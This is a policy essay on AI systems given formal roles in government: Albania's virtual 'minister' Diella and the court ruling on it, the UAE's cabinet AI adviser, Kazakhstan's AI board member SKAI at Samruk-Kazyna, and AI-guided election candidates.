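In Albania the president appoints the prime minister and the cabinet by decree. President Bajram Begaj's decree of 15 September named 16 ministers, and Diella was not one of them. Instead, the decrees contain a clause about Rama, which Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government* translates as giving the prime minister responsibility "for the establishment and functioning of the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence 'Diella'".

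Press reports give different dates for this clause. DW places it in the decree of 15 September, while Kayser-Bril's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* dates it to 19 September. The confusion probably arose because there were two decrees. According to the Constitutional Court's announcement, which appears in full in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), decree 331 of 12 September appointed Rama and decree 333 of 15 September appointed the cabinet. The clause is article 2 of decree 331. Article 1 of decree 333 has a similar sentence, and the Albanian Government used much the same words when the ministers were sworn in.

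Translations also differ on whether the clause made Rama responsible for a virtual "minister" or a virtual "ministry". Under either reading, it gives Diella no powers and makes Rama answerable for whatever the system does. The clause does not mention tenders.

### The constitutional objections

Gazmend Bardhi, the opposition Democratic Party's parliamentary leader, called the appointment unconstitutional from the start. "Prime minister's buffoonery cannot be turned into legal acts of the Albanian state," he wrote, according to The Denver Gazette.

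The legal argument is that Albania's constitution assumes ministers are people. DW reports that article 100, on the Council of Ministers, requires members who can deliberate, vote and bear moral and political responsibility. The legal expert Sokol Hazizaj told DW that a minister answers to citizens, and that no algorithm can be expected to do so in the constitutional sense. Hazizaj added that Albania's laws on data protection and the civil service do not settle who is legally accountable for an AI system's actions.

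The government could reply that it had never appointed a minister in this sense, since the decree put everything under Rama. This is a fair answer to Bardhi, but it means admitting that the title has no legal meaning. It did not satisfy the opposition, because the clause still seemed to create a new ministry. A president may not create a ministry or give a prime minister new duties without a basis in the constitution or a statute. A group of 39 deputies took this argument to the Constitutional Court and asked it to strike out the clause in both decrees.

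### What the court decided

The court examined the case on paper on 26 May 2026, rejected the request by a majority on 8 October and published its reasons on 9 November. It called the issue new and began with the general principle that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, or change who is responsible and accountable for using them.

The court then asked whether it could hear the case at all. It considered three kinds of case that the constitution allows it to decide, and the request did not qualify as any of them:

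- The court can review general rules made by state bodies. This clause affected only the prime minister and did not by itself create new powers or structures, so it was not a general rule.
- It can settle disputes between state bodies over who holds a power. Such a dispute can exist even if the bodies concerned deny it, but the deputies were not a party to one and had not been directly harmed by one.
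- It can check the eligibility and appointment of people who hold constitutional offices. Whatever the decrees called Diella, there was no such office-holder to check.

According to the published reasons, Diella is a program without legal capacity or rights of its own, so the rules on who may become a minister do not apply to it. It is not a ministry either, because a ministry has an organisation, its own assets and legal responsibility for its acts, Zëri reported.

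The request therefore failed on jurisdiction, and the majority did not rule on whether the clause complies with the constitution. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck down the clause as unconstitutional.

The opposition had argued that a program cannot be a minister. The court largely agreed, so it could not review the appointment. The decrees remain in force, as Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026) notes, and the ruling did not order the government to stop using the title.

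The general principle may matter more than the result. If an Albanian agency let software choose the winner of a tender, a losing bidder could now cite the Constitutional Court to argue that the agency's power had not passed to the software, and ask which official had exercised that power. The ruling does not obviously prevent parliament from passing a law like Germany's. The authority would then come from the statute rather than from the use of the tool.

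### What Diella does in practice

There is little public evidence that Diella already processes data on tenders, as the court's description implies. In October 2025 DW found it answering simple questions on e-Albania and saw no sign that it played a real part in decisions. At that point the government had published nothing about its training data, code or human supervision. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, said in February 2026 that there was still no public evidence of an autonomous decision-maker (Shehu, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, 2026). By August 2026 Rama was saying that Diella would eventually help to monitor state purchases and evaluate tenders, but the government had still not fully explained how (IntelliNews, *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation*, 2026).

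Rama has played down Diella's role. "Diella does not make decisions — we decide for her!" he said at the launch of a website for start-up companies, according to Euronews Albania's *Rama Clarifies the Role of Virtual Minister Diella*. He said its task was to process data quickly and give immediate answers. This puts Diella at the bottom of the scale of formal authority, with the chatbots that answer questions, or perhaps a step or two higher if officials use its analysis.

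The start-up website may deserve more attention than the minister, because software that sorts grant applications affects who gets public money. Rama said the website would use AI to process applications for government grants, replacing officials who tend to answer "no" or "come back tomorrow". Albania also uses AI to help bring its laws into line with those of the EU. According to the Albanian Government, Rama told justice officials that this involved more than 4,000 legal acts, too many for human translators and lawyers to get through in time. Brojka notes that the government introduced this use without much public scrutiny.

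### What the procurement law permits

Albania had opened its tenders to AI before Diella existed. In 2024 parliament amended the public procurement law of 2020 to allow AI in four areas, which Brojka lists:

1. Helping officials draft requests for proposals.
2. Supporting digital auctions and the dynamic purchasing system, an electronic list of approved suppliers that new firms can join at any time.
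3. Running part of the complaints system, by automatically freezing a tender when a firm complains and unfreezing it depending on the response.
4. Monitoring whether suppliers carry out their contracts.

None of these four is a general power to choose a winner. The first and last are decision support. An auction can come close to an automated decision if the lowest price wins, but ordinary software has long been able to identify the lowest bid. The complaints system is the most delicate, since unfreezing a tender can make the firm that complained lose its chance of the contract. How much the software would decide there depends on whether an official has first ruled on the complaint.

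Brojka mainly criticises the amendments for covering very little beyond where agencies may use AI. They do not specify the type of system, how an agency should buy and monitor it, or which institution is liable when it goes wrong. They also do not identify the problem that AI is supposed to solve, so Brojka considers the claim that it will reduce corruption unsubstantiated. A procurement expert whom Brojka interviewed was more hopeful, and thought AI could limit outside influence on the evaluation of bids and replace vague judgements such as "sufficient" with numbers.

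It is also doubtful that Diella will do this work. Brojka understands from public information and enquiries that AKSHI will buy a different system for tenders. This is unconfirmed, as AKSHI had not answered Brojka's questions by May 2026 and Brojka does not cite a contract or a call for bids. But it fits what is known about Diella, because a chatbot that helps people find forms needs quite different data and testing from a system that evaluates bids for a motorway.

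European rules may eventually fill some of the gaps. DW says the EU's AI Act classes such systems as high-risk and requires human sign-off. Brojka's more careful reading is that a tender system's classification depends on its task, and that one doing narrow procedural or preparatory work for a human reviewer may be exempt. Albania is not yet bound by the Act, and its own national AI strategy was still a draft in May 2026.

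### New uses for the same avatar

Diella's face and voice belong to Anila Bisha, an actor with a career of almost 40 years. According to her court filing, she signed a contract in December 2024 letting the government use them for one year for the assistant on e-Albania. She learned of Diella's promotion to minister on 11 September 2025, while she and her family were at home watching Rama present the cabinet live. Strangers began to address her as "Minister Diella", and she worried about what the avatar might say in parliament.

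Bisha is suing the Council of Ministers, AKSHI, Rama and the company that helped produce the avatar, and wants €1 million in damages. She also asked the Administrative Court to suspend the use of her image until it rules, and the court was due to hear that request on 23 February 2026. The government says her claim has no basis. Elton Peppo, a law professor at the University of Tirana, sees it as a data protection case. A person's face and voice are personal data under Albanian law, and using them beyond the agreed purpose or period is a breach.

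If her account of the contract is right, the government changed the system's purpose without revisiting the permission it relied on. This is easy to do with software because the same avatar can answer questions about birth certificates one day and speak for the state the next, whereas a human clerk would notice such a change in role.

In Berlin, Rama announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 digital assistants, one for each Socialist Party member of parliament, according to The Business Standard's *Who is Diella?*. The assistants would follow sessions, tell members what they had missed and suggest whom to "counter-attack", The Tribune reports. The government expected them to be fully working by the end of 2026.

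The assistants would have no formal authority, and parties in many countries could buy something similar. Their source is unusual, because Diella is a state system that a public agency maintains, yet Rama offered its "children" only to members of his own party. An assistant that helps the majority to attack the minority looks more like a party expense than a parliamentary service, such as summarising debates for all 140 deputies.

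### The investigation of the agency behind Diella

AKSHI runs the government's digital infrastructure and controls Diella, according to Koha. In December 2025 a court placed the agency's director and deputy director under house arrest. Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors (SPAK) suspect them of rigging the agency's tenders in favour of a criminal group. Tirana Times' *A Structured Criminal Group Inside a National Security Institution* (2025) describes accusations that they worked with criminal intermediaries and police officers to control the tenders. Koha quotes Rama as saying of the case, "we have to wait and see".

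By August 2026 prosecutors had charged the two officials with breaking procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation, and had also charged two owners of technology companies. Investigators allege that officials took kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. The authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash. As of mid-August nobody had been indicted. On 26 August police arrested Ergys Agasi, a businessman whom prosecutors regard as a central figure in the group, according to Tirana Times' *Was a Key National Security Institution Penetrated by Organized Crime?* (2026).

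Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, so the case is not evidence that anyone corrupted the chatbot. The case is still relevant because, if Brojka is right, AKSHI will buy the software meant to protect tenders, presumably through a tender.

### Which parts of a tender software could protect

Speaking at the Ministry of Justice, Rama said corruption can enter a tender when officials write the terms of reference, which set out what bidders must offer, to suit one firm. He gave the example of a tunnel-building tender from before 2013 that required bidders to have experience with music systems. He said Diella would make such favouritism impossible, and he promised to publish all the documents that companies submit.

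Both points are sensible, but there are more than two ways to rig a tender.

| Stage | How to rig it | What software could do | What people would still control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the terms | Add a condition that only one firm meets | Compare the terms with similar tenders and flag odd ones | Whether to act on a flag |
| Receiving bids | Tell a favoured firm its rivals' prices | Keep bids encrypted until the deadline | The keys and the access records |
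| Scoring | Give a favoured firm higher marks | Apply one formula to every bid | The formula and the data that go into it |
| Complaints | Press a rival to withdraw | Pause the tender at once; flag unusual withdrawals | Finding out why a firm withdrew |
| Carrying out the contract | Pay for bad or unfinished work | Track deadlines and payments | Inspecting the work |

A language model could probably have flagged the tunnel tender, since an odd requirement stands out when compared with those for hundreds of other tunnels. But "impossible" is too strong. Some unusual requirements are legitimate, so somebody has to be able to overrule the software. And an official who can run unlimited drafts through it can keep rewording the requirement until the warning disappears.

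A scoring formula can itself favour a firm, even though scoring by formula seems the safest stage to automate and stops an evaluator from quietly changing the result. Suppose two companies bid for a road contract. Each gets a quality score out of 100 and a price score, which is the lowest price divided by the company's own price, times 100.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Price | €9 million | €10 million |
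| Price score | 100 | 90 |
| Quality score | 70 | 90 |
| Total if price counts for 60% | 88 | **90** |
| Total if price counts for 70% | **91** | 90 |

Firm B wins under the first weighting and Firm A under the second. Both weightings are reasonable, and the software would apply either one correctly. An official who knows roughly what the two firms will offer can therefore pick the winner before the tender opens by choosing the weighting. If people still award the quality scores, an official could more simply still raise Firm A's score. With price weighted at 60%, six extra quality points would be enough for Firm A to win. A language model could award the quality scores instead, but then whoever writes its instructions decides what counts as quality.

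Brojka warns that if corrupt officials favoured certain firms in past tenders, a model trained on those tenders will do the same and make the result look legitimate. Semini notes that the opposition accused the government of planning to hide corruption behind Diella but did not explain how. Training on corrupt tenders is one way Diella could hide corruption, even if nobody intended it. Brojka recommends removing tenders flagged for corruption from the training data. This would help, but undetected frauds would remain in the data, labelled as good decisions.

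Automation also changes whom it is worth bribing. A small group would control the criteria, data and code for all tenders, replacing many officials who each evaluate a few. A small group is easier to watch, which helps if somebody independent is watching, but bribing its members could also influence far more tenders. Kayser-Bril, who heads journalism at the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, argues that putting such software in charge of procurement "opens the gates to corruption on a new scale".

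In other countries, people who do not award the contracts use similar technology. Brojka's examples include Alice, which Brazil's comptroller general uses to look for fraud in tenders, and an early-warning system that citizens and academics built in Spain. These tools only flag suspicious cases, but a purchasing agency cannot easily switch them off. Publishing companies' documents, as Rama has promised, would require no AI minister and hardly any AI, and it would make such outside scrutiny easier, provided that the government protects genuine business secrets.

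The allegations against AKSHI are a useful test because they describe how people may have rigged tenders in Albania. According to Tirana Times, prosecutors say the suspects used violence and intimidation to make competitors drop their complaints. Prosecutors suspect that one technology entrepreneur was kidnapped in 2025 and threatened with death to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. Software that scored every bid correctly would not prevent such coercion. The automated complaints system could even help people who make such threats, if it treated a withdrawn appeal as settled and restarted the tender at once. A better program might flag a firm that suddenly dropped a dozen appeals, but an investigator would still have to find the owner and ask why.

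## AI in the cabinet and on state boards in the Emirates and Kazakhstan

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Kazakhstan have brought AI systems into the meetings where officials make decisions, whereas Albania gave Diella a minister's title but no clear work to do in cabinet. The UAE's system advises the cabinet. Kazakhstan's is a board member of Samruk-Kazyna, the state fund that owns the country's main national companies, and the fund says the system has a vote. Most public information about both systems comes from the governments and the fund. Independent evidence is especially scarce for the UAE, where press reports largely repeat official announcements.

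### The adviser to the UAE cabinet

In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister and ruler of Dubai, announced that the National Artificial Intelligence System would become an "advisory member" of the cabinet from January 2026. It would also advise the Ministerial Development Council, a committee of ministers, and the boards of all federal bodies and government companies. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle*, the system would support decisions, analyse them in real time and give technical advice. Middle East AI News reported that the government had already tried the system in cabinet meetings.

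More detail came in September 2026, when the cabinet launched what it called the Cabinet AI Advisor. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government* describes roughly this process:

1. The system receives the programmes, policies and bills that come before the cabinet.
2. Its 32 specialised AI advisers estimate the financial, economic, social and environmental effects of each one.
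3. They compare it with practice in other countries and with the UAE's national priorities.
4. They make recommendations, using only "an approved set of inputs and sources".
5. After the ministers have decided, the system follows up on whether officials carry out the decision.

The announcement does not specify whether this is a new version of the National Artificial Intelligence System or a separate product. Neither announcement mentions a vote, and the word "advisory" suggests that the system does not have one. The system belongs on the third step of the scale of formal authority, with other advisers.

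The same cabinet meeting approved a system for issuing cabinet decisions with the support of AI agents, meant to keep work uninterrupted and speed up decisions. This system is harder to place because the announcement says only that it will operate "within a governed framework". The software might only write up what ministers have agreed, or send them papers to approve between meetings. It could also mean that a decision takes effect unless a minister objects in time, which would move the system up to the fifth step.

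Officials have published little about how ministers use the advice. The September announcement gives no example of a recommendation, or of ministers accepting or rejecting one. It stresses that cabinet business is confidential, so such examples may never appear. The closest thing to a report of use concerns the emirate of Abu Dhabi, which has its own government. In September its Executive Council held its first meeting using a platform of AI agents, and the tools "shaped discussion on key public programmes", according to The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026).

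### The claim of 70% faster law-making

The UAE also uses AI to prepare laws, as American officials have done with rule changes. In April 2025 the cabinet created a Regulatory Intelligence Office to bring AI into researching policy and drafting bills. Its software uses a map that links federal and local laws to court rulings, official procedures and public services, according to MENA Startup Digest's *UAE Cabinet Launches AI Advisor System With 32 Specialised Agents*.

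A map like this could be useful when a law changes. If the cabinet wanted to replace a business licence, for example, software could find every regulation that mentions the licence, the rulings that interpret it and the website that issues it. Human drafters miss such links and so write laws that contradict each other. Whether to replace the licence would still be a political choice.

The government's best-known claim about the office is that AI makes law-making up to 70% faster. The figure seems to have begun as a target. *UAE deploys AI system to dramatically improve performance*, in Middle East AI News, said the office "aims to accelerate legislative processes by 70%". By September 2026 the same outlet reported that it had "successfully accelerated" them by up to 70%. MENA Startup Digest attributes the result to the government and applies it to research, drafting and enactment together.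 None of these reports explains how the speedup was measured or names a law that passed faster.

Without a stated method, the 70% figure could mean several things. For a law that normally takes 12 months, cutting the whole process by 70% would bring the time down to 3.6 months. If the process is instead 1.7 times as fast, the law takes about seven months. If AI saves 70% of the time only on research and drafting, and these take four of the 12 months, the law still takes more than nine. "Up to" may also mean that the figure describes only the quickest case. It would also help to know how many of the faster laws soon needed correcting, because some of the time spent on a law goes to finding mistakes.

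### Half of government in two years

In April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed announced a much larger project to move half of the UAE federal government's sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years, for "autonomous execution and decision-making". He said AI models could already carry out a series of actions without human intervention, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*.

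The cabinet approved the first list of services in May. The public announcement, Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*, gives only four categories: services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public. These could cover almost anything a government does. Middle East AI News reports that the early phases dealt with transactions such as tax auditing and procurement, that the government presented four working agents in May, and that 50 federal bodies began 90-day projects in June to build their own.

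The first phase, mostly a survey of what the government does and which parts to convert first, had ended by September. The projects ministries had submitted could then go ahead. In November the cabinet approved FedAI, a shared platform on which federal bodies can build and run agents, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026).

The announcements do not set out what an agent may decide alone. An agent for tax audits might suggest which returns to inspect, or it might issue the tax bill. One for procurement might draft a tender or choose the winner. German and Finnish law distinguish between such tasks, and the UAE may have done so internally, but it has not published any such distinction. When officials extended the project to policy-making in August, they adopted the principle "human leads, AI enables", which does not specify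 when an agent needs approval.

It is also unclear what counts towards the half that the programme promises. A ministry could reach the target with agents that only answer questions or with agents that refuse visas, and the second would matter far more. Even rare errors would be important at this scale, because federal bodies completed more than 308 million digital transactions in a year. If agents handled half of them and got one in a thousand wrong, they would make about 154,000 mistakes a year. Many of these would be trivial, but people would need a way to get the others corrected.

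The people running the project also supervise it. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a vice president and deputy prime minister, oversees it, and Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, chairs the taskforce. Sheikh Mansour also chairs the Ministerial Development Council, which the prime minister renamed the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development. The council reviews ministries' policies and bills before they reach the cabinet and supervises the spread of AI through the government, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council*.

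In each ministry, the minister heads the team that converts services, and the team sets its own targets and indicators. The government will judge ministers partly on how fast they adopt the new system. This gives the programme political weight, which probably explains why 50 bodies could start building agents within two months of the announcement. It also gives ministers little reason to report that an agent is making mistakes and should be switched off.

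### An AI director at Kazakhstan's state fund

Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, has assets of US$96 billion, and the government is its only shareholder. On 26 September 2025 the government elected SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) to the fund's board. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) calls SKAI an independent member "with voting rights". According to Marabai's *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (2025), it can vote on strategy, finance and governance. SKAI is built on Alem LLM, a Kazakh language model, and draws on the fund's rules and the board's decisions since 2008.

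The fund's chief executive, Nurlan Zhakupov, said that people and technology were "starting to make decisions together". According to Fergana News, SKAI had a precedent in 2014, when Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, let an algorithm called VITAL vote on investments.

SKAI took part in its first meeting on 17 October 2025. Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov, who chairs the board, stressed that the fund should support domestic manufacturers. SKAI then presented figures showing that purchases from them had risen by 75% in a year, to 721 billion tenge, and a forecast that the fund would comfortably exceed its plan. *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, 2025) describes no vote by SKAI or anyone else, so SKAI appears to have acted as an analyst.

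According to the account, the fund signed 414 contracts with 516 producers in the same period of 2024. At least one of these figures is probably wrong, because each producer would normally need at least one contract. Either SKAI or the official who wrote the account may have made the mistake.

### Whether software can be a director

Under Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies, "a member of the board of directors may only be a natural person", meaning a human being. Ospanov (2025) points out in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, a lawyer's analysis for investors, that this law applies to the Samruk-Kazyna fund unless the separate law on the fund provides otherwise.

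When an association of minority shareholders wrote to the fund about the appointment, the fund replied that, under its own law, the board consists of a chairperson and "members elected by the Fund's sole shareholder". Ospanov answers that this provision determines who elects directors, not who is eligible. If it overrode the general rule on eligibility, the government could also appoint a company as a director, which Kazakhstan's ordinary corporate law does not allow. Ospanov does not go as far as calling the appointment unlawful, but his reading is more convincing than the fund's. Parliament could remove the doubt with a short amendment.

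The doubt matters because the board's decisions include the terms of large bond issues and the purchase of big stakes in other companies. Few people can challenge these decisions under the company law: a director who missed the meeting or voted against the decision, or a shareholder whose rights it infringes. The fund's only shareholder is the government, which put SKAI on the board. Ospanov therefore advises outside investors to ask for written promises of compensation in case a court annuls a decision that SKAI took part in.

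### How SKAI's vote works

The board decides by simple majority, and SKAI counts as a full member. The Kazakhstan Stock Exchange (KASE) reported six people on the board just before SKAI joined, in *Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed* (2025). After the government elected one more human that December, KASE reported eight members, a total that includes SKAI, in *Changes in composition of the Board of Directors* (2025).

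Vyacheslav Polovinko, a media analyst, told Fergana News that SKAI does not have a decisive vote because it has only one vote. This is usually true, but one vote can decide a close question. When the board had seven members, SKAI's vote would have broken any tie among the six humans. On a board of eight, if the humans split four to three, SKAI can side with the three and deny the four a majority.

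The fund publishes directors' attendance but not their individual votes. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, part of its annual report for 2025, records SKAI as present at six of the seven meetings held after its election. It explains absences only as due to "objective reasons" and doesn't specify why the software missed a meeting.

The attendance record raises a legal problem. Most of the board's meetings are absentee votes, in which directors send in ballots without meeting. The board met in person only five times in 2025, so SKAI must have taken part in at least one absentee vote, and probably several. A human presumably filled in and sent its ballot. Ospanov warns that this could count as delegating a director's work, which the company law forbids. If the ballot is invalid, the board may also have to exclude it when checking for a quorum.

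### Who carries a director's duties

Samruk-Kazyna's directors must declare conflicts of interest and may not vote where they have one, according to the fund's *Board of Directors*. The fund does not name anyone who does this for SKAI. The people who run SKAI have money at stake, even though the software itself does not. SKAI runs on a supercomputer owned by Kazakhtelecom, a company in the fund's portfolio, and shares its name with a group of AI assistants the fund is developing for its staff. A board exists partly to check on management, but if management's technicians write SKAI's instructions, they could influence one of the board's votes. Polovinko expects those instructions to remain secret.

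The fund itself seems to have become less sure that SKAI is independent. It announced SKAI as an independent member, but its later report lists SKAI only as a member and counts four independent directors, all human.

Ospanov notes that an AI system has no legal capacity and cannot be held liable. If SKAI votes for a ruinous investment, nobody can sue it or disqualify it from serving on other boards. The human directors remain responsible for their own votes, but if SKAI cast the deciding vote, nobody could be held liable for that vote. An Australian-style deeming provision would at least make an official answerable for it.

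International Holding Company, in Abu Dhabi, avoided these legal problems more simply by making an AI system called Aiden Insight a board observer with no vote. The system analyses discussions as they happen and makes recommendations to the directors.

On 1 December 2026, some 14 months after SKAI joined the board, the government replaced Zhakupov, and President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev ordered a reform of the fund. Tokayev complained of corruption, excessive bureaucracy and ineffective boards of directors, according to *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (Kemelova, 2026). This does not show that SKAI failed, because one new member could hardly have repaired the fund in a year. But the fund had promised that SKAI would improve transparency, and Tokayev was still worried that its purchasing was not transparent enough. He said that 57% of the purchases it made without competition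 were deals between its own companies. The figures SKAI gave at its first meeting showed how much the fund had bought from domestic firms but did not show whether those firms had faced any competition.

The complaint also casts doubt on SKAI's training data. The board's decisions since 2008 reflect how the fund has been run, including the habits Tokayev wants to end, so a system that treats them as a guide may recommend continuing those habits.

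### How advice can settle a decision

Governments can defend an AI adviser by arguing that it changes nobody's powers. Ministers have always relied on civil servants' briefings, and they can ignore a bad one. An AI adviser can read every bill in full, which a busy minister cannot, and may identify a cost that the sponsoring ministry has played down. The ministers remain responsible if they make a poor decision.

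This argument is good where ministers have the time and knowledge to disagree, but weaker when the adviser does most of the preparation. In the UAE, the system estimates a proposal's effects, chooses the foreign examples to compare it with and recommends what to do, so a minister who disagrees needs another source of facts. Whoever approves the system's "inputs and sources" can also influence the outcome before the meeting, for example by leaving out a critical study. The EU's Court of Justice recognised a similar problem in the SCHUFA case, when it ruled that a credit score can itself be the decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

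When the same AI system advises every level of government, a single mistake can pass through every review, which happens less often with human advisers. A proposal in the UAE may go from the board of a federal body to the ministerial council and then to the cabinet. Suppose each has a 20% chance of missing a serious flaw. If they work independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If all three rely on the same system, the chance could be as high as 20%, even though the proposal would still appear to have passed three separate checks. The real figure would be in between, because ministers also bring their own knowledge and the 32 advisers may not all make the same mistakes.

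Emirati ministers know that they will be judged partly on how well they adopt AI, and a minister who regularly overruled the cabinet's AI adviser might look like a slow adopter. The human members of SKAI's board face no such announced pressure. The UAE's adviser may therefore well have more influence than SKAI, even though only SKAI has a vote.

Recording each AI recommendation and what ministers did with it would be a first step towards finding out whether they check the advice. A high rate of agreement would be ambiguous, though, because ministers ought to follow good advice. Cases in which the advice was wrong are more informative. Officials could create such cases by occasionally putting a deliberate error in a practice briefing, then count how many ministers notice it.

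## AI candidates and party platforms written with AI

The Emirati and Kazakh governments picked their own AI advisers, but in several democracies, small parties and independent candidates have asked voters to elect a person who promises to follow an AI system. The idea of an AI candidate dates from at least 2017, when, according to Kayser-Bril, a Russian YouTuber started a petition to put Yandex's virtual assistant, Alisa, on the presidential ballot. None of the AI candidates below won a seat. Japan's Team Mirai did much better with human candidates who use AI to gather and sort the public's views.

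| Case | What the AI would have controlled | The human in charge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Party, Denmark, 2022 | The text of the platform | The party's members | 11 of about 20,000 signatures a month before the election |
| AI Steve, Britain, 2024 | Collecting the views that would guide an MP's votes | Steve Endacott | 179 votes (0.3%) |
| VIC, Cheyenne, 2024 | All of a mayor's political decisions | Victor Miller | 327 votes (3%) |
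| AI Penguin, Japan, 2025 | Sharing out a party's resources | Koki Okumura | Not put to voters |
| Gaitana, Colombia, 2026 | Organising supporters' proposals | Carlos Redondo Rincón and Luz Rincón | Under 3,000 votes (under 2%) |
| Team Mirai, Japan, 2026 | Gathering and sorting comments | The party's elected members | 3.97 million votes (6.9%), 11 seats |

### A platform drawn from fringe parties

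The artists' collective Computer Lars and a non-profit foundation started Denmark's Synthetic Party in May 2022. They trained a chatbot, Leader Lars, on everything that Danish fringe parties had published since 1970, and used it to produce the party's programme. According to The Local's *Could next party in Danish parliament be led by AI?* (2022), they hoped to reach the 15% or so of Danes who had not voted in 2019, and believed these people had stayed home because no traditional party appealed to them.

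Fringe parties' writings are an odd source for the opinions of non-voters. They record what a few committed activists wanted, and many non-voters could have supported such parties but didn't. A survey of non-voters would have been more direct. But the project was at least partly a work of art, and one of its members, Asker Bryld Staunæs, said it was meant to raise the question of how people could deal with AI "within a democratic setting".

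Dataconomy (2022) reported that a month before the November 2022 election, the party had collected 11 of the roughly 20,000 signatures it needed to take part. Even with enough signatures, Leader Lars would not have been on the ballot. The party's human members promised to carry out its programme, but they would still have had a good deal of freedom, because a programme does not specify how to vote on each budget amendment.

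### Candidates who promised to follow a system

AI Steve and VIC would have gone further and influenced individual votes and decisions. AI Steve was the avatar of Steve Endacott, an entrepreneur who stood for the British parliament in Brighton Pavilion in July 2024. It talked with residents about subjects from housing to bin collection, put forward policy ideas and asked for suggestions. Endacott had written many of the first ideas himself. In his statement to voters on Democracy Club's *AI Steve*, he said he would "physically" attend Parliament and vote as his constituents' feedback guided him. He also admitted that living in Rochdale, in the north of England, limited his time for talking to people in Brighton.

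Endacott appeared on the ballot paper as "AI Steve", but the Electoral Commission said that he, and not any AI version of him, would be the member of parliament if he won, Rappler reports. He came last of eight candidates, with 179 of 52,363 votes, according to UK Parliament's *Election for the constituency of Brighton Pavilion on 4 July 2024*.

Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, in the same year with VIC (Virtual Integrated Citizen), a chatbot he built on OpenAI's technology. Miller called himself its "meat avatar". If elected, he would attend ceremonies while VIC made the political decisions and signed or vetoed legislation, according to NewsNation's *AI chatbot on Wyoming ballot loses mayoral election*. Miller received 327 of 11,036 votes, against 6,286 for the sitting mayor.

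The two candidates offered different kinds of representation. Political theorists distinguish a delegate, who votes as constituents instruct, from a trustee, who is elected to use his or her own judgement. Endacott offered to be a delegate whose constituents would instruct him through software. VIC would have been a trustee, so Cheyenne voters had to trust the judgement of a program that could change with its next update. OpenAI shut VIC down in 2024, according to Wyoming Public Media's *Secretary of state rejects AI from registering for U.S. Senate* (2026), and Miller has since worked on a custom-made replacement. If Miller had won with the original VIC, a private company could have removed the city's real decision-maker without asking anyone in Cheyenne.

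### Who may appear on a ballot

VIC's candidacy divided Wyoming's election officials. VIC's name was on the ballot at first, Fortune (2024) reports. The secretary of state, Chuck Gray, who oversees the state's elections, objected in June 2024. Cheyenne's city clerk, Kristina Jones, replied that she disagreed and that VIC could take part, as Wolfson (2024), in *Cheyenne City Clerk Says Artificial Intelligence Candidate For Mayor Is OK*, reported. The county clerk, Debra Lee, settled the matter in July. Lee (2024), in *Statement on Laramie County ballot and Cheyenne mayoral candidate Victor Miller*, reasoned in two steps:

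1. Only a qualified elector can be a candidate. VIC was not a registered voter, so VIC could not run. Miller was one, so he could.
2. Wyoming may print the name by which a candidate is generally known. Miller was not generally known as VIC, and he had told reporters many times that he and the program were separate.

In May 2026 Miller tried again, this time for the US Senate, and asked to appear on the Republican primary ballot as "Victor". Gray's office rejected the application because of the name and asked him to confirm that he was a qualified elector and not an AI bot. Miller sued, arguing that people know him as Victor, that no other candidate had to prove they were human, and that the First Amendment protects his choice of name (McFarland, 2026, *Cheyenne Artificial Intelligence Candidate Sues For Spot On The Ballot*).

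On 29 May a federal court refused to order Gray's office to accept the application while the case continued. The court found that Miller was unlikely to win and had not suffered irreparable harm, according to the Wyoming Secretary of State's *Secretary Gray Denies AI on the Ballot* (2026). Miller amended his complaint. *Wyoming Republican U.S. Senate Candidate Files Federal Lawsuit* (Winger, 2026) reports that the case, *Miller v. Gray*, went to Judge Alan B. Johnson.

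Gray presented the outcome as a victory over AI candidates, but it does not prevent the arrangement Victor Miller has in mind. Miller's nephew, Landon Miller, made the same promise to obey an AI system and got onto the list of candidates for Cheyenne's city council under his full name. Election officials can check whether a candidate is a registered voter, but they have no obvious way to check how the candidate will make decisions. For their purposes, a candidate who promises to consult a chatbot is much like one who promises to consult a pastor. Victor Miller calls the meat-avatar method "bulletproof", and it may well be for getting onto a ballot.

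The promise to follow VIC is much less secure as a way of putting an AI system in power. A campaign promise generally does not bind the candidate, so a mayor could ignore VIC from the first day, perhaps with good reason. If the mayor always followed VIC, people harmed by a decision might argue that the mayor had given away a power the law required a human to exercise. The promise would be hardest to keep in the cases where it mattered, when VIC recommended something that the mayor thought was wrong or that might be illegal.

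### Gaitana and the rule of a hundred

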